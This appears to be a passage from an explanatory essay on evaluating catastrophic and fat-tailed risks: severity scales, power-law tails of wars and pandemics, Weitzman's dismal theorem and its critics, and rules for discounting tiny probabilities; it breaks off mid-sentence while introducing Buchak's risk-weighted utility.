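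Averaging the historical record can have the same effect, even if nobody deliberately leaves anything out. If death tolls have a tail exponent of 0.5, half of all records of 100 outbreaks would have an average below about 3,500 deaths, which is under 1% of the true expected value. The historical record also can't include human extinction, because nobody would be alive to read it.

### Severity scores

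Many organisations rate the severity of each risk on a scale such as 1 to 5 and multiply the rating by a probability or a likelihood rating. This goes badly wrong if the levels stand for powers of ten. A 10% chance of a level 2 harm scores 0.2, and a 1% chance of a level 5 harm scores 0.05. But if level 2 means 100 deaths and level 5 means 100,000, the expected deaths are 10 and 1,000, so the scores put the two risks in the wrong order. For a probability p and a level s, the logarithm of the expected harm is:

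log₁₀(p × 10^s) = log₁₀ p + s

When both ratings are logarithmic, the analyst should add them.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes both practices in engineering. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds roughly logarithmic ranks for severity, exposure and controllability. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, also widely used, multiplies a severity rank from 1 to 10 by other ranks, although multiplication has no defined meaning for ranks that only show order.

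A risk matrix, a grid that assigns a rating to each combination of frequency and severity, can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. In an example that Krisper takes from earlier critics, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both spills are arguably in the highest frequency class, but the one-ounce spill rates as a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the ten-pound spill rates as high. The one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times what the other machine spills.

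Krisper adds that such matrices can perform worse than random choice when one factor falls as the other rises. Frequency and severity are related in this way when disasters follow a power law. JPT's *Risk management*, however, summarises a review of 30 papers that recommend risk matrices as best practice and demonstrate them. It also lists range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating, among the known flaws.

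A recent survey of AI risks uses a severity scale with very wide levels. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, which the survey defined in ten areas of harm. Two of those areas were:

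| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $10,000 | at most minor injuries |
| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 deaths or injuries |
| 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat |

Levels 2 to 4 each cover a hundredfold range of monetary losses, so moving up one level multiplies the loss by closer to 100 than 10. A 10% chance of a level 5 loss has an expected loss of at least $10 billion, the same as a certain loss at the top of level 4.

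The survey ranks risks by mean severity out of 5. If this mean is an average of the level numbers weighted by the experts' probabilities, it behaves like an average of logarithms and gives too little weight to rare disasters. For example, a guaranteed level 3 loss and a 50% chance each of a level 1 or level 5 loss both have a mean of 3, but the guaranteed loss is at most $100 million, while the gamble has an expected loss of at least $50 billion.

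The published figures show some of this compression. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers have the same mean severity, 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of reaching level 5 and the second a 16.6% chance. False information has nearly the same mean, 3.44, but only a 12.8% chance. The margins of error overlap, but an analyst estimating expected harm would learn more from these percentages than from the means.

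Even the chance of reaching level 5 is a poor guide to the chance of extinction, because that level runs from a million deaths to 8.3 billion. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced much lower probabilities, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also acknowledge that the outcomes described within a level may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

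*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for both likelihood and severity, because new technologies lack the historical data for precise estimates. An analyst can still use these bands in a linear sum by converting them back into probabilities and quantities of harm before multiplying. The highest severity band then needs an upper limit, or at least a separate entry for extinction.

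### Tail exponents for wars and epidemics

Whether real disasters have tail exponents below 1 is an empirical question. Richardson's law, one of many examples in *A Master Equation for Power Laws* (2022), holds that the sizes of wars follow a power law.

Newman estimated the exponent from data on 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, with intensity measured as battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries that took part. The First World War had an intensity of 141.5 and the Second 106.3, but the highest was 382.4, for the war of 1932–1935 between Paraguay and Bolivia. Newman gives an exponent of 1.80 for the probability density. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a given intensity is always one lower, so the tail exponent is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.09. Taken literally, this tail exponent implies that the expected intensity of a war is infinite.

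It can't be infinite, because no war can kill more than 10,000 in every 10,000 people. If the fitted curve held up to that limit, about one in 660 wars above Newman's threshold of 3 deaths per 10,000 would kill every inhabitant of the countries involved. Such a war would be 26 times as intense as the most intense war in the data, and the data contain no evidence about the curve's shape that far out.

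The estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests, because the standard error covers only sampling variation. It leaves out uncertainty about where the power law begins and whether the true distribution is a power law at all. The fitting method can also bias an estimate. When Newman generated a million artificial data points with a density exponent of 2.5, fitting a straight line to the histogram on logarithmic axes gave 2.26. That is an error of 0.24, which is larger than the gap between 0.80 and 1. The war estimate uses a more reliable method, but older estimates from straight-line fits deserve suspicion.

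The hardest disagreement to settle is about the shape of the tail. Newman warns that a power law is only one of several candidates for data that span a wide range. The sizes of forest fires, for instance, cover six orders of magnitude and may follow a power law that cuts off exponentially at the top. Another candidate is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve and the mean is always finite. Two curves can fit the data on past wars about equally well and still give probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude for a war worse than any of them.

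The answer also depends on the measure used. The war between Paraguay and Bolivia ranks above both world wars by deaths relative to population, but would rank far below them by total deaths. Counts of battle deaths also leave out civilians, who would make up most of the victims of a nuclear war.

These uncertainties greatly affect the sum. In the outbreak example, a tail exponent of 0.80 gives about 3,000 expected deaths. Moving the exponent one standard error in either direction changes that to 790 or 13,300.

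*On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* explains the power-law tail in cases per county by random growth over different lengths of time. This supports the mechanism in the outbreak example, but an analyst can't use the exponent directly in a sum over future pandemics, because it describes how unevenly one virus spread between places, not how much rarer a pandemic becomes when its death toll is ten times higher. Estimating that requires a record of many pandemics, including old plagues whose death tolls historians know only roughly. Extending either kind of curve beyond the data is also risky because epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another.

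### When benefits have fat tails too

If an option has infinite expected harm and finite expected benefits, its expected value counts clearly against it. If the benefits also have a fat tail, their expected value may be infinite too, and the option's net expected value is then undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

Suppose an action has a harmful effect and a beneficial one, each with a minimum of 10 lives and a tail exponent of 0.5. If the analyst caps both at 8.3 billion lives, the expected harm and benefit cancel exactly. Making the cap on benefits four times higher gives an expected net gain of 576,000 lives, while making the cap on harms four times higher instead gives an equal net loss. Raising both caps proportionally makes these differences larger, so the expected value doesn't converge as the caps rise.

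Wilkinson illustrates the same problem with the Pasadena game, a gamble that the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, loses 2 with probability 1/4, pays 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69 in that order. Taking two losses after every gain halves the total, and other orders can give any total. The outcomes of a gamble have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

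Wilkinson argues that humanity's future has a similar structure to the Pasadena game. Beyond the point where people have specific evidence about what will happen, Wilkinson models civilisation as a number of isolated clusters, perhaps on distant planets. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. As the clusters multiply, a disaster that destroys them all becomes less likely. The total value of the future is roughly proportional to the combined number of years that the clusters exist, and is positive or negative depending on whether life in them is good or bad.

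In the simplest version, good and bad outcomes are equally likely. The probability density of a total value v is proportional to 1/|v|^(3/2) when v is far from zero, so both tails have exponent 0.5. A cap at the present population doesn't help, because most of the value at stake belongs to people who don't exist yet.

The model faces obvious objections. Growth may have physical limits, some disasters might strike every cluster at once, and a future civilisation would probably try to make its members happy. Wilkinson accepts that good futures may be more likely than bad ones, but this only makes one tail heavier than the other. The reply to the other objections is that nobody knows that unlimited growth or full isolation is impossible. If the model has even a tiny chance of being right, the overall expected value is undefined.

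This reply is logically sound, but it implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless growth makes the calculation fail as completely as a 50% chance does. A critic could answer that such an improbable model shouldn't determine whether all other choices can be compared, but that already departs from expected value, which has no rule for ignoring small chances.

If Wilkinson is right, expected value can't rank any two options that people actually face. It gives no basis for judging that saving a child is better than doing nothing when both leave the distant future equally uncertain, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good.

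One repair replaces value with a utility function that flattens out for very large gains and losses. For example, taking the fourth root of the size of each gain or loss raises the tail exponent from 0.5 to 2, which makes the expected utility finite. Wilkinson finds this unsatisfying, partly because people would be choosing their attitude to risk to make a calculation work, and wouldn't need that attitude if the world were less uncertain.

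Wilkinson's own proposal keeps risk neutrality. It compares two options by matching their outcomes in order, worst with worst, median with median and best with best. It then ignores an equal slice of probability at each end, averages the remaining differences, and takes the limit of that average as the slices shrink towards zero. Saving a child improves every matched outcome by the same amount, so the proposal correctly ranks it above doing nothing.

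The results for extinction are much more extreme. Any reduction in the risk of extinction, however slight, is infinitely better than any finite benefit to people today if the future is more likely to be good than bad, and infinitely worse if it is more likely to be bad. The method therefore restores a ranking, but the ranking depends entirely on whether lives will be good or bad on average in a period about which, under the model's assumptions, nobody has specific evidence.

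## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the replies to it

Infinite expected values had already appeared in climate policy, from more ordinary assumptions than Wilkinson's isolated clusters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derived one from a standard utility function and textbook statistics. He called the result the dismal theorem, and critics have since disputed nearly every step of the derivation.

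### From a bell curve to a power law

The model has two periods, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is set to 1, and C is future consumption after climate damage. Weitzman works with the logarithm Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means no change and Y = −4.6 means a fall to 1% of today's level. With the utility functions that climate economists usually choose, one more unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.

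The theorem concerns a price: how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit that was certain to arrive in the future. Economists call this price the expected stochastic discount factor:

E(M) = β·E(e^(−ηY))

Here β reduces the value of later utility. If Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is finite for every s:

E(M) = β·e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

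With η = 2, μ = 0, s = 1 and no discounting, a sure unit in the future is worth 7.4 units today. It is worth so much because it arrives even in the worst outcomes, when people need it most.

Weitzman then supposes that nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from n observations, which loosely stand for the findings of n scientific studies. They start from a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs before they see the data. Weitzman's prior is proportional to 1/s^m, so a higher m makes large values of s less likely but never impossible. Averaging the normal curve over every value of s that the data leave open gives a Student-t distribution:

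f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(n·v)]^(−(n+m)/2)

Here v is the average squared deviation in the data. This curve looks much like the normal one near its centre, but its tails follow a power law. The probability of a very low Y therefore falls as a power of its distance from the mean, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. As in an outbreak whose length follows a power law, the exponential growth outpaces the power-law decline. The expected discount factor is therefore infinite for any finite n.

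The infinity can come from extremely low levels of consumption. Suppose there are 50 observations with an average squared deviation of 1, and m is 1. As Y falls, its contribution to the price peaks when consumption is about 12% of today's level, then shrinks until consumption is below a ten-billionth of today's level, and then grows without limit. With 10 observations, the contribution never shrinks as Y falls.

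### A floor under consumption

Since nobody can live on a ten-billionth of today's consumption, Weitzman adds a floor, D, at which people die. The floor depends on how much a society would pay for a small cut in the risk of its own destruction. Call this amount L, in multiples of consumption per unit of probability. It works like the value of a statistical life, with a civilisation in place of a person. If death has a utility of zero and η is above 1, then:

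D = [1 + (η − 1)·L]^(−1/(η−1))

Weitzman suggests that L is about 100 for an individual, which puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption when η = 2. L is presumably much higher for a whole civilisation, and a value of 1,000 would lower the floor to 0.1%. The table gives the price of a sure future unit in the example above, first when the spread is known and then when people have to estimate it.

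| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Known spread | 50 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4 | 8.8 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 7.4 | 9.0 | 70 |
| 0.01% | 7.4 | 9.0 | 380 |
| None | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

With 50 observations, the theorem makes no practical difference unless the floor is absurdly low, but with 10, the price depends mostly on the floor. More generally, Weitzman says that for any given floor, enough data bring the price close to its true value, but for any given amount of data, a low enough floor makes the price arbitrarily high. The theorem therefore matters most for dangers that people know little about. Weitzman includes climate change among these but excludes large asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions.

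The value of L also has a large effect on simpler calculations. Weitzman calculates that with L at 1,000 and η at 2, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33% if L is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. Weitzman admits that such a floor is artificial, and defends it only as better than the other ways of making the price finite. But nobody has a reliable way to measure L, so an analyst who makes the price finite this way still has to choose a value that largely determines the answer.

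### Warming above 10°C

The model is abstract, but Weitzman's later article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), shows more concretely how much depends on the tail. Its example is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. Weitzman fitted a Pareto (power-law) distribution and a normal distribution to these figures. Both give a 50% chance of a sensitivity above 3°C and a 15% chance above 4.5°C.

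The curves still roughly agree at 6°C, where the Pareto curve gives a 6% chance and the normal curve 2%. At 10°C the Pareto curve gives 1.4% and the normal curve 7 in 10 million, which differ by a factor of about 20,000. Observations of the middle of the range can't show which curve is right.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment kept the best estimate of 3°C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and gave a very likely range of 2–5°C. Its 2023 synthesis report repeated the likely range. If both curves now give a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, the chance of exceeding 10°C falls on both, to 0.2% on the Pareto curve and about 4 in a billion on the normal one. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 500,000.

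Weitzman's earlier figures were more alarming and are harder to defend. The 2009 article averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, added an allowance for carbon escaping from thawing soils, and got a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. The economist William Nordhaus objected to the averaging. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives the example of two samples, one with 10 observations and one with 10,000. Averaging the upper limits of the two estimates gives a limit more than ten times too high, because a proper combination would rely almost entirely on the larger sample. Weitzman called the figures crude and said his argument didn't depend on them.

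How much the chance of extreme warming matters depends on the harm that an analyst attaches to it. The damage function in DICE, Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, reduces output by the fraction 0.002388T²/(1 + 0.002388T²) at a warming of T degrees. At 10°C, the loss is 19%. Weitzman points out that if output grows by 2% a year for two centuries, this loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to lowering annual growth to 1.9%. Nordhaus meant the function for small temperature changes only. Weitzman cites research on heat stress that makes 19% look far too low. It projects that after a warming of 11°C to 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors would kill.

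The shape of the damage function also determines whether the expected loss is finite. Suppose the chance of exceeding a temperature T has a tail exponent a, and consumption falls as T^(−γ) when T is large. By a condition that Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, derives, expected utility is then finite only if:

a > γ(η − 1)

In DICE, γ is 2. Weitzman's Pareto curve for the 2007 range has an exponent of about 3, so expected utility is finite as long as η is below about 2.5. But Weitzman prefers a function in which consumption falls exponentially with the square of the temperature. With the same coefficient, this function raises the loss at 10°C only from 19% to 21%, but it makes expected utility infinitely negative for any power-law tail and any η above 1.

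### Replies about the tail

Several critics deny that the tail is as fat as Weitzman supposes. The prior is an obvious target because it rules out no value of s. Millner doubts that consumption growth has the symmetries that would justify this prior. Under the principle of maximum entropy, another common way to represent ignorance, a positive quantity such as s would have an exponential distribution, which Millner says would make the tail of Y thin.

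In Weitzman's main example, however, an exponential prior on s still leaves the expected value of an extra unit infinite. For any given s, that expected value contains the factor e^(η²s²/2), which grows faster than an exponential prior can fall. The average over s is finite only if the prior puts a ceiling on s or falls at least as fast as a sufficiently narrow bell curve. People may have good reasons for such a prior, but the average then depends on how confidently they exclude large values of s that they have never observed.

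Nordhaus argues that scientists do have such reasons, since they learn about the climate mainly from physics and not by drawing samples from an unknown distribution. He also proposes a ceiling on climate sensitivity, based on a 400,000-year record from Antarctic ice in which temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation exaggerates how strongly the gas warms the planet and so gives an upper limit. That limit is about 11°C, and Nordhaus suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

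If the method is sound, it removes temperatures of 20°C or 30°C from the sum. But an upper limit on temperature doesn't guarantee any minimum level of consumption. The limit is also close to the level at which the heat-stress research predicts deadly conditions for half of humanity, and nobody knows how much consumption would remain at that temperature.

In a simple model that Millner describes, a more sensitive climate takes much longer to reach its final temperature, so warming by any given date has a maximum even if climate sensitivity has none. Discounting then reduces the importance of the hottest outcomes, because they come last. Millner doesn't think this settles the matter, because the maximum keeps rising with time and consumption would surely reach zero at some finite temperature. If η is 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes expected utility infinitely negative, with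 or without a fat tail.

Nordhaus used historical data to test more directly how far consumption can fall. He collected output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and compared levels ten years apart. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. The tail exponent was 4.2 for all falls of at least 15% and 2.4 for those above 70%.

Since the value of an extra unit of consumption is (1/C)^η, its average is finite if η is less than the tail exponent of 1/C. Nordhaus puts the limit one higher, apparently by applying a condition for the probability density to an exponent for the chance of exceeding a given loss. Under the correct limit, an exponent of 4.2 is well above an η of 2. The exponent of 2.4 exceeds 2 by less than its standard error of 0.75, which Nordhaus notes is itself an underestimate because the periods overlap. The most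 extreme observations all come from Liberia.

These results count against Weitzman's model, in which the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail, so the price is infinite for every positive η. They are weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because Liberia could receive aid, its people could leave, and it could trade with countries that hadn't collapsed.

### Replies about willingness to pay

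Other critics accept the infinite price but deny that it matters, because it applies only to the first small amount of consumption that people send to the future. Once they have sent some with certainty, future consumption can't fall to zero, and further units become much less valuable. Several economists have made this argument, which Millner reviews.

Suppose future consumption will equal today's, except for a one-in-10,000 chance that it will be zero. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit of guaranteed future consumption is infinitely valuable. But people who weigh the loss today against the future gain would set aside only 2.9% of their consumption, so an infinite value for the first unit is compatible with a modest total sacrifice.

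Millner replies that no climate policy can deliver a sure unit of consumption. Cutting emissions only changes the probabilities, and because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long, catastrophic outcomes remain possible under a wide range of policies. In one influential model of climate sensitivity, the tail exponent is only 1. If policy can't change that exponent and γ is 2, expected utility is infinitely negative under every policy once η exceeds 1.5.

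The sum then no longer ranks the policies. An analyst could cap the temperature, find the best policy, and then raise the cap to see how that policy changes. Millner shows that if the best policy converges as the cap rises, it converges to giving up all consumption today, which nobody would accept.

Nordhaus also argues that a terrible tail is irrelevant to a decision if no option affects it. Suppose asteroid impacts have an infinite expected loss, but no available defence could stop the largest asteroids. Those impacts would be equally likely whatever anyone did, so they would give no reason to choose one defence over another. For climate change, the question is how much a policy reduces the chance of the worst outcomes. The 2009 theorem doesn't address this because its model contains no policies.

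### Replies about utility near zero

The most successful replies concern the utility function. If η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Such a function implies that we should pay however small the chance of impact, even 10^(−1,000,000). In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

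Cato (2020), in *From the St. Petersburg paradox to the dismal theorem*, compares the theorem with the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, because the prize doubles as its probability halves, so the expected prize is infinite.

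A similar game for consumption shows the connection. Suppose consumption has a 1/2 chance of falling to half of today's level, a 1/4 chance of falling to a quarter, a 1/8 chance of falling to an eighth, and so on. With η = 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in these cases, so each case adds 1 to the expected value, as in the coin game. With η = 2, the cases add 2, 4, 8 and so on.

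The usual remedies work less well for losses. Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of the coin game finite because it flattens large gains, but the same curvature makes large losses worse. Limiting the casino's funds also solves the coin game. If the casino can pay at most about $1.1 trillion, the expected prize is only $41, and doubling that limit barely changes it. In the consumption game with η = 2, a floor on consumption also makes the total finite, but each halving of the floor doubles the total.

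Millner suggests replacing the usual utility function with one that levels off in a controlled way:

U(c) = ζ·(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

Here ζ sets the scale and sign, and ν (nu) determines what happens near zero. If ν is zero, this is the usual function. If ν is positive, utility and marginal utility are both finite at zero consumption. Millner calculates the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption for η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution of consumption growth. The price is finite for every positive ν, but it falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1. It hardly changes when ν is above 1, so Millner thinks values in that range may suit fat-tailed risks.

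The drawback of this stability is that, when ν is 1, an extra dollar is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone at today's level of consumption. Relative risk aversion at today's level is then 0.8, lower than in the logarithmic case. When ν is 0.001, the extra dollar is worth about four billion times as much to the person with nothing. Anyone who finds 2.4 too low has to choose a smaller ν, and the result then depends heavily on which value they choose.

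Averaging people's attitudes to risk may not solve the problem either. Millner constructs a population in which everyone has a bounded utility function but some people fear low consumption more than others. The sum of their utilities can still be infinitely negative at a positive level of consumption, because a very few extremely cautious people dominate the total. The example assumes that there is no upper limit on how cautious people can be, which is as debatable as assuming no upper limit on climate sensitivity.

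Millner's last objection is that Weitzman's model describes a catastrophe as a fall in consumption, when it would also reduce the number of people. The model in effect uses the average utility of whoever is alive. Millner prefers to multiply the number of people, N, by the amount by which their average utility exceeds a fixed critical level, α:

W = N·(Ū − α)

This rule reduces the effect of catastrophes on the total. If everyone dies, W is zero, however low their consumption was beforehand. The infinite loss in Weitzman's model therefore comes from treating extinction as the limit of extreme poverty, and doesn't measure how bad extinction would be. An analyst who counts people directly has to defend a quite different value.

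### A statistical test

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, examined whether the expected social cost of carbon is infinite in three models that the US government has used to estimate it. They ran each model 100,000 times with different parameter values. Any finite set of results has a finite average, so they used the largest results to estimate the cost's tail exponent and tested whether it was below 1, which would imply an infinite expected value.

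DICE and another model, PAGE, had thin tails. With relative risk aversion of 1 and well-being discounted at 1% a year, one standard estimator gave DICE an exponent of 9.0. The third model, FUND, had an exponent of 0.62 under the same assumptions, with extra weight for losses in poorer regions. FUND's exponent was 0.54 when well-being was discounted at 0.1% a year and 3.5 when the rate was 3%. Heavier discounting makes the tail thinner because the distant future is the most uncertain.

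Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 estimates from 148 earlier papers. The published version, *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), describes the result as qualified support for the theorem. It reports that the support from FUND holds at low discount rates and for most estimators.

The test is useful because it replaces an argument about an abstract model with estimates from models that governments use. But it can only detect the uncertainty that the modellers put in. PAGE, for example, draws its parameters from triangular distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, which tends to make the far tail thin. Weitzman complained that modellers leave out the extremes, and a thin tail in such a model doesn't answer that complaint. The spread in the collection of published estimates partly reflects disagreements about discounting and method rather than uncertainty about the climate.

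### The tail without the infinity

Weitzman didn't defend the infinity for long. He called it a "side show" in the 2011 article, and in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013) he called an infinite social cost of carbon "absurd", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of emissions. A thinner tail, a different utility function or heavier discounting of the distant future can each remove the infinity.

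A much simpler model in the 2013 paper shows what remains. It has only two outcomes, an expected one with consumption C and a catastrophe with consumption K and probability p. If cutting emissions raises consumption by the same percentage in both, the social cost of carbon is proportional to:

(1 − p)·C^(1−η) + p·K^(1−η)

Suppose C is 1, η is 2 and the catastrophe has a chance of one in 1,000. If it leaves people with 1% of today's consumption, it raises the social cost of carbon by 10%. If it leaves them with 0.1%, the cost doubles, and with 0.01% it is 11 times as high. The social cost of carbon still depends on how bad the worst case is, even though nothing here is infinite and there is no fat tail.

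Nordhaus distinguishes between strong and weak tail dominance. Suppose engineers must decide how far from a fault to allow buildings, and they consider rarer and rarer earthquakes. Tail dominance is strong if the safe distance keeps increasing without limit, and weak if it levels off only after they have included very rare earthquakes. Nordhaus found no convincing case of strong tail dominance but agreed that the weak kind can be extremely important, so he disagrees with Weitzman much less than the argument over infinity suggests.

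Weak dominance is hard to escape, because being unsure whether the tail is fat has a similar effect to a fat tail. Suppose an analyst can't decide between Weitzman's two curves for climate sensitivity and gives each a 50% chance of being right. The chance of exceeding 10°C is then 0.7%, which is half the figure from the Pareto curve and about 10,000 times the figure from the normal curve. To bring the chance close to the normal curve's figure, the analyst would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the Pareto curve was wrong.

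## Changing the weight of probabilities

Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, however small. An alternative is to keep the values of the outcomes the same and change the weights. Some philosophers would ignore the smallest probabilities, while others would give extra weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best.

### Ignoring very small chances

Suppose a stranger offers a passer-by a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension for a small sum of money. The passer-by doesn't believe it. But if the promise has any chance of being true, the stranger can raise the offer until its expected value exceeds the price. This case, which philosophers call Pascal's Mugging, illustrates *fanaticism*, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good.

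The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed an early version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713, thought that people should treat very improbable cases as impossible. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits this, partly because decision-making is a practical activity and can't require infinite precision. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) went further and argued that we should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them. Shrinking them would not be enough, because the stranger could compensate by promising more.

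The simplest form of the rule drops every outcome whose probability is below a set threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then takes the expected value as usual.

Proposed thresholds vary widely. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists three. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, but thinks that people can reasonably differ. In the outbreak example with a tail exponent of 0.5, Buffon's threshold would exclude the one-in-28,800 chance of extinction, which accounts for half of the expected deaths, but Condorcet's and Monton's would include it.

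Most published estimates of existential risk as a whole are far above all three thresholds. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at one in six, including one in 10 from unaligned artificial intelligence and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. But someone following the rule could still ignore a risk this large, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely someone describes it. Spread evenly over the hours of a century, one in six becomes about one in 5 million per hour. Someone who considered each hour separately would ignore every one of them under Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's, and so ignore the whole risk. The same would happen under Monton's threshold if they divided the century into intervals of about ten millionths of a second.

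Kosonen considers a repair that treats outcomes of equal value as the same. This doesn't fully work, since every extra second of survival could add a little value.

The same problem arises in ordinary gambles. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and a large limit and pays that many dollars. With a limit of 20,000, the game pays nearly $10,000 on average and can't cost the player more than $1. But each result has a chance of only about one in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold, so ignoring results below the threshold leaves none to average.

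The rule also treats a tiny chance of a prize as no better than no chance. Its defenders could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen says more complicated cases still lead to a conflict with dominance. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) adds that people who treat the probability of a state of the world as zero won't take any bet on it. They would refuse to pay one cent for a ticket that paid $1 million if an asteroid struck, even if they thought the chance was one in 100,000.

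Some people apply the threshold to the chance that an action will make a difference. Kosonen thinks this is the strongest form of discounting to use against work on existential risk, because a single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe may well be below a reasonable threshold. But it fails when many people have to act. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 50,000 operators each have one interceptor, with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of hitting it. If they all fire, they have a 92% chance of stopping the asteroid. If each follows Buffon's rule and firing has a small downside, nobody fires. Applying the threshold to what everyone can do together would avoid this, but it would then no longer exclude the 1,000 small projects in the earlier portfolio example.

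### Cutting off the tails

A more careful version, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end. In Pruss's game, ignoring a probability of one in 10,000 at each end removes about two results from each and leaves the average almost unchanged. Dividing a risk into hours makes no difference, because the rule depends on how the outcomes rank, not on how many parts the risk is divided into.

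Its main weakness, according to Kosonen, is that it can lead people to pay for something they could have kept for free. Suppose the slice is 1%, and a woman holds a ticket with a 10% chance of reaching a final round, where she would have a 5% chance of winning $1 billion. Her overall chance of winning is 0.5%, so she ignores it and pays $10 to change the final-round prize to a sure $1,000. If she reaches the final round, changing back would give her a 5% chance of $1 billion, which she doesn't ignore, so she pays another $10 to do it. She has spent $20 to end up with the gamble she started with. Some serious problem seems unavoidable, since Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of valuing tiny chances has at least one of three.

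Kosonen argues that tail discounting would probably not ignore extinction, even if extinction were very unlikely. Some possible futures are better than extinction and others are worse, so extinction falls somewhere in the middle when outcomes are ranked from worst to best. This holds only if the worse futures are likely enough to fill the slice ignored at the bottom. If an analyst of the outbreak counts only deaths, extinction is the worst outcome, and tail discounting that ignores the bottom one in 10,000 would ignore its one-in-28,800 chance entirely.

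The rule might also exclude unlikely futures in which people settle space or create vast numbers of digital minds. Kosonen replies that even without these futures, conservative estimates still give a very large expected number of future people.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, set out in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), changes the weight of large probabilities as well as small ones. Part of the case for it comes from choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the prize depends on which one comes up:

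| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People typically prefer B to A because B is certain, but they prefer C to D because both will probably pay nothing and C has the larger prize. No utility function can produce both preferences. On tickets 1–89, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so independence requires people to ignore those tickets when comparing each pair. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

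Buchak's theory permits both choices by giving up independence. It arranges the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and calculates:

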